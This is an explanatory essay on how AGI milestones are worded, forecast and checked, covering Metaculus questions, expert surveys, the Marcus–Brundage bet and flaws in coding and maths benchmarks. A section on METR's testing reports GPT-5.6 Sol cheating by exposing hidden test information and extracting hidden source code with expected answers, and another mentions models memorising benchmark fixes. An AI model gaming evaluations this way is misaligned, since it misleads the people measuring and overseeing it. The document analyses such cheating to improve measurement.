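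People often specify the model but not the rest of the system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests, so a bet on "a score above 90%" could defensibly have been settled either way.

It can be easier to settle whether an AI has done a physical task than an intellectual one. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* requires a robot to take dishes out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time. Two observers with a stopwatch could mostly agree on whether a robot had done this, once they had timed a few people to estimate the average.

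It is harder to specify who will judge whether a milestone has been met. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten predictions for the end of that year, including that AI, in a generic harness and without extra training for the purpose, would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a game about as hard. In August the forecaster scored all ten with a lot of help from the AI models Fable and Sol. That is reasonable for checking one's own predictions, but people with money at stake would probably want a judge that isn't one of the systems being judged.

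### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

One of the most cited dates for AGI comes from *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a question that the forecasting site Metaculus opened in January 2020. The question is about when a single system will meet four conditions, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. By 2023, Metaculus had given it a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*.

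| Condition | How well it has aged |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Badly. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and nobody ever won the silver prize, so a judge would have to guess the standard |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Badly. Questions of this kind have been public for years, so a high score may reflect memory |
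| Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, using images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Badly. The score is now easy, but outsiders can rarely check the limit on training data |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Fairly well. It still tests learning, but somebody has to bother to run it |

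The limit on SAT exams in the training data causes the most trouble. It was meant to stop developers from drilling a system on the test. But developers now train models on huge amounts of web text, which could easily include ten old exams, so a strict judge might disqualify a model that can do far harder mathematics.

The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This stops a developer from bundling four specialised programs. Blockchain News relays a post of 14 February 2026 in which Ethan Mollick counted every condition except the Atari game as met. But the report credits several models with meeting them, which isn't enough if one system must meet them all.

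Some people bet on the details of the criteria more than on AI. On the play-money site Manifold, one trader bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of its Atari and "unified" requirements. Another participant refused to bet because the market relied on the agreement of "industry experts", whom they considered biased.

Metaculus accepts either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developer that its system could meet the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. Accepting the developer's statement is practical, but it gives an interested party a lot of influence over the outcome. If no developer makes such a statement and nobody runs the tests, the question stays open even if some system could meet the conditions.

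Over 19 months, the Metaculus forecast moved 22 months later while AI improved. The median was 14 October 2026 at the end of 2024 and 19 April 2027 eight months later. The site's question list of 26 July 2026 gave 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters.

The passage of time alone can explain this delay, so it needn't mean that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI. At the end of 2024 they gave a 25% chance of the milestone by September 2025 and 75% by May 2029. If the probability rises evenly between the published points, they gave it about a 45% chance by 26 July 2026. The milestone hadn't been reached by then, and spreading the remaining 55% over later dates in the same proportions would put the new median in early 2029. The actual median was a few months earlier than that.

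### The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

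The word "every" makes this criterion very demanding. An AI that met the standard in all but one occupation would fail, so the date depends on the last occupation where AI meets it. An AI company's unreleased model wouldn't count either. But AI is compared with how people performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise as professionals start to use AI.

A footnote to the same survey describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that performed at the 95th percentile in every occupation could satisfy the main definition but fail the one in the footnote. A system that beat the best people at nearly everything but did very badly in one small profession could fail the main definition while satisfying the footnote.

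The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do so before 2100, experts gave a 25% chance that the agreement would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, with the well-known date of 2050 as the median.

Multiplying by 80% gives a rough idea of the overall probabilities:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
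|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. This calculation combines medians from different answers, so it may not match any one expert's view. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

The panelists were also forecasting what a panel would say, which isn't quite the same as forecasting AGI. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal works through the difference for an earlier question about "rapid" AI progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. She should give a 36% chance that the panel will say "rapid", because 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

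An unreliable panel has the opposite effect when the event is likely. If the same expert expected the panel to be equally unreliable about AGI, an answer of 80% would mean she thought AGI itself was about 86% likely. The panel would also take time to agree, because nobody will test an AI in every occupation. Panelists would have to rely on partial evidence, and the doubters might hold out for years. If the experts expected agreement to take three years, their 2050 median would imply AGI in 2047.

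The Institute has good reasons to ask about the panel. It wants to score forecasts for accuracy, but people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also trusts the group more than any individual member. But as titotal points out, someone who expects AGI and trusts the panel can give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will say anything. One superforecaster admitted misreading the earlier question, and the Institute misdescribed the results before correcting its report. The obvious solution, which titotal recommends, is to ask both questions.

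### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage say four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts and four test the limits of the most capable people.

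| Level | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and plot |
| | 2. Answer similar questions about new novels, including about what the text only implies |
| | 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts |
| | 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
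| Experts | 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert |
| The most capable people | 7. Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement |
| | 8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays on the same terms |
| | 9. Make Nobel-quality, paradigm-shifting discoveries on the same terms |
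| | 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Marcus wins. Someone who cared only about the charities' money would need to be at least 91% confident of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000) to take Brundage's side. Both men have pledged to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charity. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

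A panel that both men accept will decide the bet, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could have done it for a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This avoids the problem with the Atari game, where a lack of interest can look like a lack of ability. But the judges must then decide what a system would have done, which is much harder than checking what it did. The bet also allows some tailoring to each task, provided the tasks don't need ten completely separate systems.

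Marcus and Brundage have already had to clarify two tasks. The biographies and obituaries must now match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries, which seems too high a standard for an ordinary adult. In the mathematical task, the AI must convert all 20 proofs, taken from papers that rely on mathematics already available in formal libraries or reachable with a limited amount of extra reading. A system that succeeded 95% of the time would have only a 36% chance of a perfect score, and it would need a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance.

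Even if AI did the six easier tasks, Brundage would need two of the last four to win the bet. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair if the bet is meant to define AGI, since hardly any person could win both a Pulitzer and a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage claim more modestly that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Failing to reach eight would be weak evidence against it.

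As of late 2026 the bet is unsettled, and no panel has ruled on any of the tasks. In September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion started by gleem on Physics Forums. Because he is one of the two bettors, his opinion doesn't count as a ruling.

OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is relevant to the last two tasks. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI said that an unreleased model had produced the proof and that GPT-6 Astra had helped formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, Brundage could cite it for the discovery task, although the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts and how much people contributed. Formalising one proof is also evidence for task 10, but it doesn't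 show that Astra could formalise 20 proofs from different fields.

### How much of the gap is wording?

Metaculus's forecast of 2028 and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 are 22 years apart, but they are different groups' answers to different questions. One can see how much the question matters by comparing the same group's answers to different questions, and how much expectations matter by comparing different groups' answers to the same question.

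| What stays the same | What changes | Median dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | From "weakly general AI" to the stricter "first general AI system" | August 2028 and October 2032 | About 4 years |
| The Institute's experts | From 80% success on eight-hour software tasks to AGI | 2030 and 2050 | 20 years |
| The Institute's AGI question | From experts to superforecasters | 2050 and 2047 | 3 years |
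| The Institute's software question | From experts to the general public | 2030 and 2037 | 7 years |

The stricter Metaculus question includes a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. It also requires robotics. The stricter criteria add about four years to the Metaculus forecast, while the Institute's experts expect a 20-year gap between a software milestone and AGI. The same forecasters can therefore give very different dates when the milestone changes.

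The 22-year gap can't be divided exactly between wording and expectations, because nobody knows what date Metaculus forecasters would give for the Institute's question. That question differs from Metaculus's stricter one by requiring success in every non-physical occupation and agreement from a panel. If the forecasters gave the same date for both, about 4 of the 22 years would come from wording and about 18 from different expectations. If they gave 2042 for the Institute's question, 14 years would come from wording and 8 from expectations. The only way to find out is to put both questions to both groups. The groups should also report dates in the same way, because 2050 is a conditional median and the gap between the overall medians is closer to 29 years.

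Some disagreement remains even when the wording is fixed. Brundage's side of the bet makes financial sense only if he is at least 91% confident of winning, yet a week after he made it, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him a 17% chance. Brundage and the forecasters were considering the same ten tasks and deadline. They might have expected different judges, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

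Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Better wording can show what these people disagree about without resolving the disagreement.

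### A milestone for practical agentic autonomy

The following draft is an illustration, not an established test:

> By 31 December 2028, a publicly sold agent completes at least 80% of 100 unseen paid remote tasks. Each task takes a professional 4 to 8 hours. The agent works from one written brief, receives no human message during the run, and costs less than the professional's fee. Judges assess the work blind, and cheating counts as failure.

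An organisation independent of the developers would collect the tasks from jobs that clients paid for in 2025 and keep them private. Agents may later take over the easier jobs, so fixing the year keeps the milestone from being self-polluting in Newman's sense.

Professionals in each field would do the same tasks as the agent, from the same briefs. Three other professionals, without knowing which work came from the agent, would decide whether a client should pay for each piece. The agent completes the task if at least two of them accept its work. The organisers should publish the acceptance rate for the human work too. If judges accept only 85% of it, an agent that reaches 80% is close to human performance.

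Each agent gets one attempt per task, using the version customers can buy and the same settings throughout. Its costs include all computing and software. At the typical prices in the Remote Labor Index, a six-hour task would earn a freelancer only about $100, so an expensive agent could fail on cost despite doing excellent work.

Cheating includes finding the professional's finished work, secretly hiring a person, interfering with the assessment and inventing results. The organisers replace faulty tasks before anyone sees the scores. If they can't agree whether an agent cheated, a panel named in advance decides within 60 days, and a tied vote counts as failure.

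### Why 80 successes aren't enough

The draft could require an agent to complete 80 of the 100 tasks, or to have a success rate of at least 80% on tasks of the same kind. An agent that completes 80 has met the milestone as written, but this isn't good evidence that it would succeed at least 80% of the time on other such tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would still have about a 15% chance of completing 80 or more.

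To support the stronger claim that the true rate is above 80%, the organisers can ask how likely a score would be if the rate were exactly 80%. The chance of at least *k* successes in 100 independent tasks is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.8^*i* × 0.2^(100 − *i*), adding the terms from *i* = *k* to 100

Here C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* tasks succeed. With a true rate of 80%, the chance of at least 86 successes is 8.0%, and the chance of at least 87 is 4.7%. An agent with a lower true rate would be less likely to reach either score. So 87 is the lowest score that lets the organisers reject a true rate of 80% or less at the 5% level.

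This stricter rule will fail some good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 85% would reach 87 successes only about 35% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% would do so about 88% of the time. Using 1,000 tasks would lower the required score to about 82%, but professionals would need to spend roughly 6,000 hours on the human versions instead of 600. With only 20 tasks, the agent would need a perfect score.

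The calculation also assumes that success on one task doesn't make success on another more likely. If the 100 tasks include ten very similar spreadsheets, an agent may get all ten right or all ten wrong. Such a set provides less evidence than 100 independent tasks, so the organisers should draw tasks from many clients and occupations, and raise the pass mark if results still cluster.

The chance that some agent passes by luck rises above 5% if many enter. If ten agents each had a true rate of exactly 80% and their results were independent, there would be a 38% chance that at least one reached 87. A headline about "the first agent to pass" would then be weak evidence. To guard against this, the organisers could retest any passing agent on another 100 unseen tasks.

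### Changing one clause at a time

Each clause of the draft can be changed without touching the others, but the new milestone will then test a different claim.

| Clause in the draft | Changed to | Claim that the new version tests |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly sold agent | Any agent, including an unreleased one | Somebody has built an agent with this ability |
| At least 80% | At least 50% | An agent is often worth trying when its work is quick to check |
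| Unseen tasks | A published benchmark | An agent does well on tasks its developer may have prepared for |
| Paid remote tasks in many fields | Programming tasks only | An agent can do half a day's programming alone |
| 4 to 8 hours | About 40 hours | An agent can keep a week's work on course |
| One written brief | A short, vague request | An agent can work out what a client wants |
| No human message during the run | Up to three human messages | An agent needs little supervision |
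| Below the professional's fee | No cost limit | An agent can do the work at some price |
| Judged blind by professionals | Marked by automatic tests | An agent can produce work that passes those tests |
| Cheating counts as failure | Any accepted work counts | An agent can produce work that looks acceptable |

Some of these changes would probably move the date by more than a year. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, lowering the success rate to 50% could bring the milestone forward by about 14 months, based on the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 50% and 80% success. Extending the tasks to a week could delay it by about 11 months on the same assumption. Paid work in many fields may not follow METR's trend, so these figures are only a guide to which clauses deserve the most debate before the test begins.

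Changing the price limit could have an even less predictable effect. An agent might succeed on 85 tasks with a limit of $150 per task, but only 60 with a limit of $50. The first result would matter to a company assessing what the technology can do, and the second to a client deciding whom to hire. Both could use the same test if the organisers published the agent's score at several price limits.

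## Testing a claim that a milestone has been reached

Developers rarely announce results in such exact terms. More often, a company publishes a high score, and outsiders have to work out what the company tested, how it counted success, and whether the system would do as well in ordinary work.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

In ARC-AGI-3, an AI plays small puzzle games without instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private set of games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept Astra's private reasoning and condensed long histories.

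These percentages compare the number of actions Astra needed with a human baseline, rather than giving the share of games it finished. The baseline for each level is the median among only the players who completed it, so it is a somewhat higher standard than "a typical person". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score on the public games at about 48%.

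The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. Showing that Astra learns new games better than its rivals therefore requires Standard scores, while showing that a customer could get near-perfect play from it requires Provider Adapter scores.

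A shared harness may not suit every model equally. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in recommending settings that help its models, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra also show a large effect.

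Comparing scores across the harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra's gain over Sol was 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large improvement. Some people claimed that it makes Astra an AGI, but ARC Prize doesn't make that claim.

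### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Evaluators can agree on the harness and the tasks but still disagree about what counts as completing a task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

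| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If horizons double every four months, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress, but it comes entirely from scoring the same runs in different ways.

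METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the model does the task as set. This may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed without one. Counting cheating as success is worse, because an employer who wants working software gains nothing from an agent that finds the answer key. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

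METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol wasn't significantly beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR also thinks prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Closing the loopholes, clarifying the rules and rerunning the tasks would probably be more informative than arguing about which figure to use.

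Whether the choice of rule matters depends on the milestone's threshold. All three estimates for Sol are above eight hours, so it would reach an eight-hour milestone under any of the rules, although the interval for the lowest estimate extends down to five hours. With a threshold of 40 hours, Sol would miss the milestone under METR's usual rule but reach it under the other two.

### Too few long tasks

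METR had difficulty with Sol partly because it had too few very long tasks. Transformer describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Estimates of 71 or 270 hours therefore depend on extending the curve far beyond the longest tasks.

Luck also matters more when a test has few tasks at the top of its range. Suppose it has five tasks longer than 16 hours, and a model has an even chance of completing each. The model would complete four or five of them about 19% of the time, which would make it look much more capable than it is, and it would complete one or none equally often. The longer tasks in METR's November update were meant to help with this problem, but they don't make horizons measured on the older suite more reliable.

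### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems from real open-source Python projects, and the model has to fix each one without seeing the tests used to grade its solution. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems.

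OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. Software engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem description never mentioned. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", so it would reject a correct fix that used any other name.

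About 82 of the 500 problems are therefore faulty. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, which means the best score was already close to the practical maximum, so the slow rise was weak evidence that models had stopped improving at programming.

A model could still do better by remembering the answers, so a higher score near the top of the scale could reflect better memory alone. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on what it knew about a later version of the software.

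OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%).

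A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. At least 105 of the passes must therefore have come from broken tasks, or at least 56 by the lower count of broken tasks. Some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

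*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, found that 15–24% of the whole set was unsolvable. This may still be consistent with OpenAI's figures, which include tasks with weak tests that are broken but easy to pass. Without the tasks whose main fault was weak tests, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25%.

Strict tests lower scores, while weak tests and memorised answers raise them. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so anyone using "80% on SWE-Bench Pro" as a milestone should first check which tasks the model passed.

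### A saturated mathematics test

FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. GPT-5 Pro once held the record with 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the newer model scored 98%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the test's problems in the meantime and removed seven, leaving 43. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but 19 faulty problems can't account for such a large rise. Astra's 98% on the new set means it missed only one problem.

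OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't, so there was no sign that access had helped. Astra's score is also reassuring because, if the model missed only one problem in the whole set, it must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch had kept from OpenAI.

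The test is now saturated, because a better model could score only slightly higher than Astra. Models can still improve a lot at mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives each model the same 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The model has to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%.

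Astra scored 98% on one hard mathematics test and 3% on another. Neither test could establish whether a system has reached a milestone described as "research-level mathematics", because the description is too broad. Bloom chose the 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, and a different mathematician might have picked an easier or harder set.

### Good engineering, rejected research

A high score on a sound test may not carry over to real work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

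Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing power for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering except for one bug in the harness, which the researchers had to patch. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors still rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

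Poor judgment was a large part of the problem. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human graders and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

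Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, Codex. Sol found a better dataset but made many of the same mistakes. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But some of the failures don't depend on the graders' taste. For example, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

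Before seeing the results, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the results contradicted this prediction too. The study supports the claim that agents can do the engineering for this kind of research, but it is evidence against the claim that they could do the research alone in mid-2026. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic deliberately limits, and newer models might do better.

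Getting a paper past ordinary reviewers is an unreliable test, though it may seem simpler. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes, so the number of submissions matters as much as the acceptance.

### Developers who felt faster

People who use AI every day can misjudge whether it saves them time, so their impressions may not be a reliable test of whether it has reached a milestone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, studied 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one.

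Before starting the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

That trial used tools from early 2025, so it can't show whether today's agents save time. It remains useful as evidence that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect, even after experiencing it. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools:

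| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than the second trial shows. Some people refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour, down from $150) may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

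Leaving out a few tasks on which AI saves a lot of time can hide most of its benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If she withholds the long task from the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR has since tried other methods, which have their own errors. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of METR's technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true benefit. The estimate covers only tasks that people gave to the agent, and some of those may not have been worth doing without the agent.

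METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

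The respondents' recollection that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 also deserves some caution, because the first trial measured a slowdown at around that time, though in different people doing different work. Self-reports can help establish how people use AI and what they find helpful, but testing a claim that it makes them twice as productive requires comparing their work with and without it.

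### Once, reliably and in use

To show that an AI can do something once, a developer may need only one success, provided that others can verify it. A proof in Lean is close to ideal because software can check every step, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. The developer should also disclose the harness, the cost, any human help and the number of failed attempts. Failed attempts don't invalidate a correct proof, but they affect what others can expect when they try. Observers also need to check that the system didn't look up the answer or exploit a fault in the test.

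Testing a claim that an AI *does something reliably* requires many unseen tasks and repeated attempts. In Epoch's early tests on FrontierMath Tier 4, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems. Together they solved eight, so only four were solved both times. Those four are a better guide to what the model could repeat than the total of eight, which gives a fair idea of what it could sometimes do.

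Even a perfect record may leave considerable doubt. An agent that completes 30 out of 30 independent tasks could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. The tasks also have to resemble the work the milestone describes. Three hundred bug fixes with automatic tests wouldn't show that an agent can choose a research direction, as the rejected papers illustrate.

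If the claim is that people *use AI for something*, the evidence has to come from their work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints on a major research site acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise could come from authors being more willing to disclose AI use, and the figures miss those who don't mention it. In software, Claude Code accounted for about 4% of the changes that programmers save to GitHub, a large code-sharing site, according to a figure METR cited in February.

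Usage figures show that people have adopted a tool, but not whether it helps them. Developers in the 2025 trial chose to use AI on many of the tasks where it was allowed, and it slowed them down.

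## Four disputed milestones

### Coding agents in November 2025

Towards the end of 2025, many programmers became convinced that coding agents had suddenly started to save them time. They still disagree about when this happened and whether better models were the reason.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Simon Willison used a preview in Claude Code over the preceding weekend, as he describes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025). The model did most of the work on a new version of one of his software libraries, which added 2,022 lines and deleted 1,173 in two days. When his preview ended on Sunday evening with a few problems left to fix, he switched back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He thought the new model was excellent, but he couldn't say with confidence that his work had revealed a meaningful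 difference between the two.

Six weeks later, Willison (2026) took a different view, writing that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where a small improvement takes models across "an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems become solvable. GPT-5.2 came out in December, but Willison placed both models in November, as does the programmer Martin Fowler (2026) in *November Inflection*. OpenAI's November releases were GPT-5.1 and versions of it for programming, and Willison names GPT-5.1 instead in the label for his posts about the turning point.

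The mistake is small, but it suggests that people worked out the date afterwards. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (2026) quotes Willison as saying that it "took a little while" to become clear that coding agents had got good in November. Other programmers reached similar conclusions, and Willison collects some of them in *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*. Karpathy wrote that agents basically didn't work before December and basically had worked since. The writer Paul Ford chose November, and said he would have paid somebody $25,000 for the website rebuild that Claude Code did for him. Max Woolf, a former sceptic, considered Opus 4.5 an order of magnitude better than models released only months earlier.

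In *AI #149*, the blogger Zvi (2026) quotes a stronger claim from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny said that Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had written all of the roughly 40,000 lines of code he contributed in the previous thirty days. This shows how much work he gave the agent, but he was describing his own product, and the figure doesn't measure how much he had to correct.

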